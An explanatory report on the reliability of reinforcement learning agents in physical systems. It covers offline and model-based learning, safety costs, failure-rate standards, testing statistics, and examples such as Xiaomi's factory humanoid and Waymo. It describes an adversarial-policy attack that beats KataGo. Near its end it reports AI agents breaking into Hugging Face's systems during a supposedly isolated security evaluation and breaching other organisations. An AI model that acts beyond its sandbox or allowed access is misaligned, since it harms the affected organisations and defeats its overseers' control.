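# Reliability of reinforcement learning agents in the physical world, and the risks of learning from logged data and learned models

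## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and where its experience comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number its designers attach to good outcomes. The method has produced superhuman players of board games and video games. Engineers also want to use it to control machines such as robot arms, cars and the cooling plants of data centres. Failures there are more serious than losing a game, and trial and error can itself break things or injure someone. Developers therefore look for ways to train agents on records of past behaviour or inside a learned model of the machine's surroundings. Both approaches avoid the danger of training on the real machine but introduce errors of their own.

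### The loop

A robot arm in a factory might pick metal parts out of a bin and place them in slots on a moving line. Ten times a second, a camera above the bin and sensors in the joints report the *state*, which includes the arm's position and speed, where the parts lie and where the next free slot is. The agent responds with an *action*, which is a set of motor commands and an instruction to open or close the gripper. The physical effects of that action produce a new state a tenth of a second later, and the agent receives a *reward* of 1 if a part has just come to rest in its slot and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one trip from bin to line, and it ends when the part is in the slot or has gone astray.

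A state, action, reward and next state together form a *transition*, the basic unit of data in this report. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may give one fixed action per state or probabilities over several actions.

Strictly speaking, a state contains everything that affects what happens next, but real sensors don't measure all of it. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives wear on motors and joints as an example. No sensor on the robot arm measures this wear, so the same command can have a slightly different effect in June than in January.

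Nobody tells the agent which action was right. This is the main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where every training example comes with its answer. The reward for a good grasp also comes only about five seconds later, when the part lands in its slot, and the learning method has to work out which of the fifty commands in between led to the reward. The agent must also *explore*, which means sometimes taking actions it does not currently rate as best, because it has no other way to find better ones. A common method is to pick a random action with some small probability ε and the best-rated action otherwise. With ε at 0.05 and ten decisions a second, the arm would carry out a random motor command about once every two seconds.

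### Return, horizon and value

The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With γ = 0.99, a placement fifty steps away counts for 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, of its full reward. With γ = 0.9, it counts for only about 0.005, so training would barely reinforce picking anything up.

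The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is called the *effective horizon*, and it is roughly how many steps ahead the return counts. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or ten seconds of the arm's work. At γ = 0.999 it is 1,000 steps, or a minute and forty seconds. The weights shrink gradually, so at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

Many methods learn a *value estimate*, also called a Q-value and written Q(s, a). It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. If these estimates are accurate, the agent only has to take the available action with the highest Q-value.

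The arm could in principle measure these values by finishing many episodes and averaging the returns. Most methods take a shortcut that rests on a simple identity, the Bellman equation: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, give the standard update built on it, known as Q-learning:

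Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best-rated action in the next state, then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum.

Suppose the gripper is around a part and the current estimate for "close the gripper" is 0.40. The agent closes it and receives a reward of 0. In the next state, with the part held, the best action has an estimate of 0.80. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. With α = 0.1, the estimate for closing the gripper rises from 0.40 to about 0.44, even though the part has not yet reached the line. Over many episodes, updates like this spread the effect of the placement reward backwards from the release to the swing across and then to the grasp.

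Gammelli and colleagues note that Q-learning converges to the correct values when the estimates are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A robot arm with a camera has far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead, generalising from states the agent has seen to similar ones. The network can produce an estimate for any action, including one nobody has tried. The update then uses that estimate to correct others, as if it had come from experience. In live training, the agent eventually tries an overrated action, and the real reward lowers the estimate. An agent learning only from a fixed log cannot try the action, so it does not get this correction.

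Motor commands are continuous, which makes the maximum over a′ hard to compute. A common solution is the *actor-critic* method, which uses one network for the policy (the actor) and another for the value estimates (the critic). The critic's Bellman update uses the actor's next action in place of the maximum, and training shifts the actor towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

### Three sources of experience

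All of this learning requires transitions, usually in very large numbers. A developer can get them from live trials, a fixed log or a learned model of the environment.

In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent runs its current policy, records what happens, updates the policy and runs it again. Many online methods are *off-policy*, meaning they can learn from data that earlier versions of the policy produced, which they keep in a replay buffer. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) stress in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that these methods are still online, because each new policy collects more data and adds it to the buffer.

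Live trials with the arm are slow. At six seconds a trip, it makes 600 attempts an hour, so a million attempts would take 69 days of continuous running. Thousands of copies of a game-playing agent can run at once, but the factory may have only one arm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention other systems with control steps that last from an hour to several months, and they describe most real systems as so slow-moving, fragile or expensive that every piece of data is hard to obtain. The policy also performs badly early in training. The arm drives the gripper into the side of the bin, drops parts onto the line and wears out its joints. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that "almost all physical systems can destroy or degrade themselves and their environment", which includes any technician working within the arm's reach.

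Developers can sometimes write a simulator from known physics, train the policy in it, and then move the policy to the hardware. This is common in robotics, but it requires a good simulator, and for many systems nobody has one. Cooling plants and the handling of soft objects, for example, are too complex to model properly.

*Offline* reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, learns from a fixed log of past behaviour. Training adds nothing to the log, and the policy runs on the machine only after training ends. Such logs often exist already, because the new policy usually replaces something. For example, a hand-programmed controller might have run the arm for two years, with human operators taking over by remote control whenever parts jammed, and with every command and its result recorded. The *behaviour policy* is whoever or whatever chose the recorded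 actions, here the mixture of the old controller and its operators. Often nobody can write that policy down, and Levine and colleagues allow for this in their definition.

In *model-based* reinforcement learning, the developer uses the transitions to train a *world model*, a network that takes the present state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. In the simplest version, training minimises the squared difference between the predicted next state and the actual one. Given the view of the bin and a motor command, the arm's world model would predict where the gripper and the parts will be a tenth of a second later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces an imagined *rollout*, in this case a whole pick-and-place attempt. (A real sequence of actions and outcomes is also called a rollout.) Some researchers reserve "world model" for networks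 that first compress camera images and predict in the compressed form, but in its wider sense the term covers any learned predictor of this kind.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of such a model. The first is planning at decision time. The agent simulates many candidate sequences of commands, scores each by its predicted reward, carries out the first command of the best sequence and then plans again from the new state. The second is training on simulated experience. In Dyna-Q, a method from 1991, the agent follows every real transition with a batch of extra Q-learning updates on simulated ones, so it learns more from the same amount of real data. The main attraction of both uses is that they require fewer real trials, but an optimiser working inside a model tends to exploit errors that make the predicted reward too high.

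A world model learns from data collected in live trials or taken from a log. A developer who trains the model on a log and then trains the policy only inside the model combines offline and model-based reinforcement learning. The arm does not need to move until training is finished.

### Copying the log, and leaving it

The simplest way to learn from a log is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. For each recorded state, the policy outputs an action, and training reduces the gap between that action and the recorded one. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards, so if some operators placed parts cleanly and others often fumbled, the policy learns from both alike. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to tell good actions from bad. It can in principle combine a good grasp from one episode with a good placement from another, and so outperform every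 operator in the log.

Either way, the new policy will meet situations that the log does not contain, because the states the arm gets into depend partly on physics and partly on the actions the policy takes. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations and actions in the training data and those met in use. Gammelli and colleagues describe how it grows under behaviour cloning. A small error by the clone might leave the gripper a centimetre to the left of where the old controller would have had it. The log holds few examples from there, so the next action is a little worse and takes the gripper even further from the situations in the log.

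In offline reinforcement learning, the actions also shift, because the aim is to depart from the recorded behaviour wherever something better seems available. The world can also change independently of the agent, for instance when the factory changes supplier and the parts arrive shinier than before.

*Coverage* is how well the log represents the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. Even a very large log can have poor coverage. If a careful controller does the same thing every six seconds for two years, the log will contain very little about what happens when the arm approaches the bin from the other side. DAgger, one known remedy for drift in cloned policies, runs the learner's policy, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and adds the answers to the training set. This fills the gaps in coverage that affect the learner, but it requires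 running an unfinished policy on the machine or in a good simulator of it.

### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

People use these words almost interchangeably when they talk about machines that work or fail, and for the arm they come apart quite easily.

*Reliability* is how often the task succeeds. A robot arm that puts 99 of every 100 parts in their slots under normal working conditions is 99% reliable, regardless of how serious the one failure is.

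*Robustness* is whether the arm still succeeds when conditions change, such as with a new lamp over the bin, a worn joint, or shinier parts. An arm can score 99% for a year and drop to 60% the morning after someone moves the camera. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe a formal version in which designers specify a set of ways the environment might behave and train the policy to maximise its return under the worst of them.

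*Safety* depends on whether failures do harm. A robot arm that freezes whenever its camera image is unclear may be safe even though it is very unreliable. Another arm might deliver every part on time while swinging at full speed through the space where a technician reaches in to clear jams. Its success rate would be high despite this danger, and might stay high even after an injury.

*Security* concerns failures that somebody causes on purpose, for example by putting a sticker on a part to confuse the camera or by altering records in the log before training starts. Even if the arm fails on only one arrangement of parts in a million, an attacker who has found that arrangement can produce it every time, so a low average failure rate offers little protection.

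### Why harm gets its own signal

A penalty for injuries is a simple way to put safety into the reward, but it lets an agent offset injuries with higher output. Suppose a robot arm receives 1 for each part it places and −100 each time it strikes a person. A cautious policy that places 10,000 parts in a week and strikes nobody scores 10,000. A faster policy that places 10,300 parts and strikes a technician twice scores 10,100, so training will prefer it. The optimiser is working correctly on the reward the designers chose. A larger penalty raises the number of extra parts needed to outweigh an injury, but enough extra parts will still outweigh it.

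A *safety cost* avoids this by keeping harmful events in a signal of their own, held under a limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the problem as a constrained one:

maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for k = 1, …, K

R(π) is the return of policy π, each Cₖ(π) is the accumulated cost of one kind of harm, and Vₖ is the maximum cost the designers will accept. For the arm, one cost might count contacts with people and another the moments when the grip exceeds its rated force. Handling more parts does not justify exceeding either limit. Because each harm has its own signal, violations can also be counted separately, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend reporting them for each constraint so that a fall in dropped parts does not obscure a rise in contacts. Where the right limit is unclear, designers can use a variant called the budgeted decision process to learn a policy for a range of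 limits. The operator can then compare the return under each limit and choose one.

Control engineers usually write a constraint that must hold at every step, which is how Schoellig and colleagues set out the general problem. The constrained problem above instead limits a total or an average, so any limit above zero permits some violations. At 600 episodes an hour, a limit of one contact per thousand episodes allows the arm to strike someone every hundred minutes on average.

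## How often an agent may fail in games, in conversation and in the physical world

Whether a failure rate is bearable depends on what one failure costs, whether anyone can undo it, whether somebody checks the output before it takes effect, and how often the agent repeats the action. A rough formula combines these:

expected loss per hour = n × p × (1 − c) × L

Here n is the number of attempts per hour, p is the chance that an attempt fails, c is the share of failures that someone catches or reverses in time, and L is the loss from a failure that gets through.

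Suppose a writing assistant spoils one draft in ten and its user throws out 95% of the bad ones. One draft in 200 then goes out with a mistake, and most such mistakes require only an apology. The robot arm with a 99% success rate fails six times an hour, and nobody checks each grasp before the arm makes it. That rate may be tolerable if all six failures are dropped bolts that someone can sweep up, but it is intolerable if one of them is a blow to a technician's head.

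The formula treats a thousand small losses as equal to one large loss of the same total. A factory can budget for scrap this way, but it needs a separate limit on injuries.

### Games, and what an average leaves out

An agent can fail often in games because a loss has no consequences beyond the game itself. The board is reset after a lost game of Go, and a program can lose a million practice games without hurting anyone. Researchers therefore rate game-playing agents by their average results, such as win rate.

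*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave, Tseng and colleagues, 2022) showed how much such an average can miss. The researchers froze KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and used reinforcement learning to train a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. Yet the attacker played Go poorly enough that human amateurs beat it. Its main method was to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it could no longer save the stones. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help.

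Such rings rarely form when both players are trying to play well, so the weakness hardly affected KataGo's ordinary results. Its developers later added positions like these to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean, Pelrine and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others: a different network architecture and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new versions of the ring.

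In Go, the failures led only to lost games. A factory robot with the same weakness could pass an acceptance test on a thousand typical parts and then fail on every part of an unusual shipment, even without an attacker. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list this problem among nine challenges for reinforcement learning on real systems. They point to an alternative objective, conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst episodes, say the worst 5%, instead of over all of them. Training with this objective puts more weight on bad outcomes, but only those that appear in the data.

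### Conversation, where the reader does the checking

A person usually sees a chatbot's mistake before it has any effect in the world, and can ignore the answer, ask again or look the matter up. The essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* describes a chain in which one language model summarises a web page that someone wrote with help from another. It notes that such chains fail all the time but are still useful enough for people to build on. It warns that people may come to depend on these tools, making failures that were once a nuisance serious.

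People also tolerate fewer failures when nobody checks the output first. In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Alyssa Vance (alyssavance, 2022) compared language models with staff at McDonald's, which serves about 70 million people a day. She assumed one news story a year about an employee shouting racist abuse at a customer, and guessed that reporters pick up a tenth of such incidents. That makes ten incidents a year in some 25 billion encounters, or one in 2.5 billion. When she worked on an automated drive-through for the company, the language model was not allowed to generate any text, and people approved every spoken line in advance.

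The number of conversations matters as much as the lack of a check. One offensive remark per million conversations would seem excellent to a single user, but at the scale of McDonald's, with 70 million conversations a day, it would mean 70 offensive remarks a day.

### Small errors over a long task

Reliability per action also differs from reliability per task. If a task has N steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ.

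| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails a 100-step task almost two times in three. To finish the task 99% of the time, it must get each step right 99.99% of the time, or make one error in ten thousand steps.

Both assumptions behind the formula can fail. Errors are often not independent, because one error can make the next more likely, as when a cloned policy drifts away from its log. Long tasks are then harder than the table suggests. But if a few badly moulded parts cause most of the errors, the errors are concentrated in a few tasks and more of the others finish without any.

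The larger correction is for the agent's ability to recover from errors. If the agent still errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the 100-step task succeeds 90% of the time. If it repairs 99 in 100, the task succeeds 99% of the time, the same as if it had made a hundredth as many errors and repaired none. A robot arm that adjusts its course ten times a second works largely this way, since most of its commands are slightly off and later ones correct the error.

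But recovery takes time and information. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list delays in sensors, motors and rewards among their nine challenges, along with the need to choose actions at the speed of the machine. An agent can't save a slipping part if the camera image showing the slip arrives after the part has hit the floor.

### Xiaomi's humanoid on the car line

Few figures from working factories are public, but Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, has published some for a humanoid robot in its car plant. According to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*, which relays a company statement on the social network Weibo, the robot worked autonomously for three hours in March 2026 at a station for self-tapping nuts, which cut their own thread as they turn. It succeeded 90.2% of the time. By July its success rate at this station had risen to 98%, one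 percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The rate was 90% for two newer jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins.

Clubic explains that the nut is hard to handle because its grooved surface changes the gripping position each time and a magnet pulls the locating pin slightly out of place. The robot combines two cameras with touch sensors in its fingertips, because reflections cause errors in the camera images and accidental contact between the fingers causes false touch readings. Its software combines reinforcement learning with a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The robot also has to keep up with the production line, which allows 76 seconds per part at its fastest.

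CHIP (2026) converts the success rates into failures per shift. If the 76-second cycle from March still holds, eight hours contain about 379 cycles. At a 98% success rate, the robot fails nearly eight times, or once every 63 minutes. A person at 99% fails about four times, or roughly once every two hours. At March's rate of 90.2%, the robot would have failed every 13 minutes.

Being one percentage point behind human workers therefore means twice as many failures. Whether this matters depends mostly on how quickly anyone notices them. If the station detects a badly seated nut and a technician needs three minutes to refit it, eight failures take up 24 minutes of one person's day, and the robot may still be worth its cost. If bad nuts go unnoticed into finished cars, eight a shift is far too many. So far, people have supervised the work. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success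 Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) describes the March trial as a supervised "internship", and Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, noted in July that human intervention was still necessary.

Xiaomi's July report gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts handled, as Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out. CHIP adds that outsiders do not know how the company counts attempts, how long a repair takes, or whether the 98% success rate would hold over several weeks of changing batches. The comparison with people is also unclear, because TechNode calls the human figure a "qualification rate", which may mean the share of finished work that passes inspection rather than the share of attempts that succeed.

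In November the company shifted its focus from success rates to endurance, announcing an eight-hour task at the side-panel station in a post on X that Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026) reproduces. It claimed that the robot can "autonomously detect and correct anomalies" and said that the work met the station's needs for the day. It did not disclose how many panels the robots sorted, how often they failed or whether people stepped in. Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce* reports that the video shows two humanoids at work, a counter that ended at 8 hours and 5 minutes, and two battery charges of unstated length. One robot dropped a panel, and a third robot on wheels picked it up. This recovery was useful, but without a count of drops there is no way to tell whether the station has improved on July's 90% success rate.

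### Failing at the task and failing dangerously

None of Xiaomi's percentages measures safety, because a robot that fails to seat a nut may simply stop without harming anyone. Safety engineers count only the failures that could cause harm.

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as the circuit that halts a robot when someone breaks a light beam at the edge of its cell. A *dangerous failure* prevents the safety function from working. In the robot example, the robot would keep moving after someone broke the beam. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the standard defines four safety integrity levels (SIL) by the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Civil aviation uses a similar scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular AC 25.1309 sets the maximum rate for a catastrophic failure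 condition, one that would probably destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board, at about one per billion flight hours.

| Requirement | Limit per hour | Equivalent in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | one in 11 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | one in 114 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | one in 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | one in 11,400 years |
| Airliner, catastrophic condition | 10⁻⁹ | one in 114,000 years |

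With a 98% success rate, Xiaomi's robot fails at its task about once an hour. An emergency stop built to SIL 2 must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Both figures can apply to the same workstation, because the first counts failed tasks and the second counts dangerous failures of the emergency stop.

Even the stricter limits allow some failures across a large fleet. Ten thousand robots that each work 2,000 hours a year run for a total of 20 million hours. At the SIL 2 limit, their stop functions would fail up to 20 times a year. A failure would injure someone only if a person was in the robot's way before the next inspection revealed the fault.

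The hourly limits apply to random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks or a sensor that burns out. Engineers estimate the rates of these faults from records of similar components. For mistakes in design and software, which IEC 61508 calls systematic failures, the standard prescribes development and testing methods instead of a rate. A neural network that misreads a certain reflection will misread it every time it appears, so its errors are systematic, and component records don't cover them. This is a good reason to leave the safety function to simple, conventional equipment and let the learned policy fail within the limits that equipment enforces.

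That arrangement depends on having a safe state to fall back on. A robot arm bolted to the floor can brake and stay where it is, but a humanoid on two legs must keep balancing and falls over if its power goes off. According to Clubic, the controller of Xiaomi's robot puts balance first, then safety constraints, then the task. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. At a workstation designed for people, most of the neighbouring workers would be closer than that.

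### Human drivers as the yardstick

The obvious standard for an agent that drives is the human driver. alyssavance estimated human drivers' reliability from the US rate of about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. She compared this with a text-generation system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which had reached about 99.997% reliability, or one failure in roughly 33,000, and estimated that human drivers are better by around five orders of magnitude. She also estimated that airline pilots make about one fatal error in a billion chances, and that guns cause one accidental death per 20 million rounds fired.

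Readers of the essay objected to the decision count. ArthurB, a commenter, pointed out that drivers make a great many small decisions rather than 100 life-or-death ones a mile, and that another decision can easily correct most of the wrong ones, as when a driver who drifts towards the kerb steers back. Ivan Vendrov added that much of human safety comes from caution. For example, a driver who sees something puzzling ahead slows down before working out what it is.

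The estimate also depends on which event counts as a failure. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, put human drivers at one mistake every 400,000 miles. At alyssavance's 100 decisions a mile, that is one mistake in 40 million decisions, 250 times the rate for deaths. A rate per hour avoids the need to count decisions. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 100 million miles take 3.3 million hours, so one death in that distance is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This rate is in the range that IEC 61508 assigns to SIL 2 and is about 300 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic condition. Human driving looks less extraordinary by this measure, but matching it would still be very demanding for a learned policy.

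Other commenters attributed part of people's reliability to their surroundings. RedMan mentioned a century of work by road and vehicle engineers, who have made crashes less likely and less deadly. Bucky argued that if people were unreliable at a task, it would not exist or would be less demanding. Another reader, dadadarren, argued that people have shaped everyday jobs around human mistakes, and that an AI system makes different ones. A crash barrier helps when a driver dozes off, but not when a car brakes hard on an empty motorway because its software has misclassified a shadow.

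These objections show that one in 10 billion is a poor measure of skill per decision, but they do much less to lower the standard a replacement must meet. A commenter called JBlack argued, about surgery, that if people are reliable only with the help of tools and procedures that suit them, and a machine can't use those, then people are still the more reliable choice. A driverless car must match human drivers' rate of deaths and injuries per mile on roads built for humans. ArthurB would compare it with a rested and sober driver, and Douglas_Knight with the average of the drivers it replaces, which for a taxi service means taxi drivers.

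### What another nine costs

Engineers count reliability in nines, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine, while 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that progress there was a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, a decade before such cars were common anywhere, and said his team at Tesla got through two or perhaps three nines in five years. alyssavance had likewise written that each additional nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

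Both describe experience without offering measurements. Xiaomi's figures allow a small check. Between March and July the robot's failure rate fell from 9.8% to 2%, a factor of 4.9, which is about 0.7 of a nine in four months. At that pace a full nine takes nearly six months. Tesla's two or three nines in five years took 20 to 30 months each. The time needed to gain a nine therefore varies a good deal between problems, which is unsurprising because Xiaomi's robot works at a single workstation while Tesla's system has to handle every road in a country.

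It is harder to say whether the effort required stays constant within one project. If it did, Xiaomi would go from 98% to 99.99% in about thirteen months. But two data points are too few to tell, and the company's November announcement didn't add a third.

Later nines may also take more work, because engineers improve a system by studying its failures, and failures become scarce as it improves. A robot that succeeds 98% of the time produces a hundred failures in 13 shifts. At 99.99% it needs about 2,640 shifts, or more than seven years at one shift a day. The work per nine can stay level only if the developer finds failures ten times as efficiently each time, for example by running ten times as many robots or by producing rare situations in simulation. A car maker with a large fleet on the road can do that for a while, but a factory with two humanoids would struggle. Sometimes a single fix,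 such as a better fingertip sensor, removes many kinds of failure at once, so progress may come in jumps. Karpathy's rule is a plausible planning assumption for a company whose fleet is growing, but there is little evidence for it.

### When language models act

Mistakes are easier to tolerate in conversation than in physical machines, but the difference is smaller when a language model also takes actions. Many language models now work as agents that write and run code, operate a browser or change files for hours at a time, and nobody reads each step before it takes effect.

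METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level. This length, called the model's horizon, is measured by the time a skilled person would need for the task. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% thus shortened the horizon by a factor of almost eleven. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, and extending that curve to 99% would give a horizon of about seven seconds. This figure deserves little trust because it lies far beyond what METR's tasks can measure, but it indicates that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to the length of tasks a model can do dependably. Newer models have much longer 50% horizons, and METR considers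 its estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A success rate of 50% is still useful in software, because a programmer can discard failed attempts. The programmer can start ten agents on separate copies of the same code and keep a version that passes the tests. If the attempts are independent and the tests are sound, at least one succeeds 99.9% of the time. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". A robot that damages the thread in a casting cannot start again with an undamaged copy of that casting.

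But he also put production software in the same class as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Software's advantage is that an agent can work on a copy and test its changes, but an agent that works directly on a live system has neither safeguard. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. Engineers can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot recall a leaked password or a payment that has cleared.

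## How much testing it takes to show that failures are rare

A requirement of one failure in ten thousand is only useful if someone can check that a machine meets it. Testers must infer the failure rate by running trials and counting failures, and the inference is weak when there are few trials.

### What 63 successes in 70 trials show

Suppose the factory arm places 63 of 70 test parts correctly. Its observed success rate is 90%, but a worse arm could have had a lucky day and a better one an unlucky day. The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval after the two statisticians who devised it, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. It assumes that every trial succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the chance of exactly k successes in n trials is

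P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. The lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which 63 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the p at which 63 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 63 out of 70 the interval runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. At 600 attempts an hour, the arm might fail 117 times an hour or 25 times.

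A policy that succeeds in 27 of 30 trials has a measured success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 73.5% to 97.9%. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. If one policy succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, a laboratory needs about 430 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Few laboratories have the patience for that, and many check the results as they come in. Stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the chance of a false finding, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) develops a test for comparing robot policies that permits early stopping and still keeps the false-finding rate below a chosen limit. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning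 Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a small number of trials to compute a lower bound on one policy's performance in a new setting. Both methods make good use of scarce trials, but neither can demonstrate 99.9% reliability with only 70.

### The rule of three

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%:

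(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the arm fails at most about once in 100 attempts. (This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the interval above splits it between two.)

| Success rate to support | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Time at 600 trials an hour, no failure |
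|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | about 470 | 30 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 5 hours |
| 99.9999% | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | 208 days |

An arm that only just meets the requirement, with a true success rate of 99%, will almost certainly fail the test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an arm must fail no more than about once in 2,800 attempts, which is 1/28 of the failure rate the requirement allows. A developer who expects a few failures should therefore plan a longer test that allows for them.

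### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

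That figure is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet that really caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that it was better, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. After 3.9 million miles with no reported injuries, a fleet could show that its injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

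*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's model, like those of Mobileye and Volvo, relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This does not affect RAND's figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It hardly affects the figure of 11 billion either, since a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But the approximation fails for much safer cars. For a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, it gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths.

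### Waymo's 270 million miles

In 2016 the largest test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, 93% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault.

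The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates the crash rate human drivers would have had. Waymo starts from police crash records and mileage data for the areas where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. By a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It could not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

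Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 69 reported Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The fleet is also growing quickly, so comparisons over time need crash rates per mile. Most of the crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of the 186 reported so far in 2026, the Waymo was standing still.

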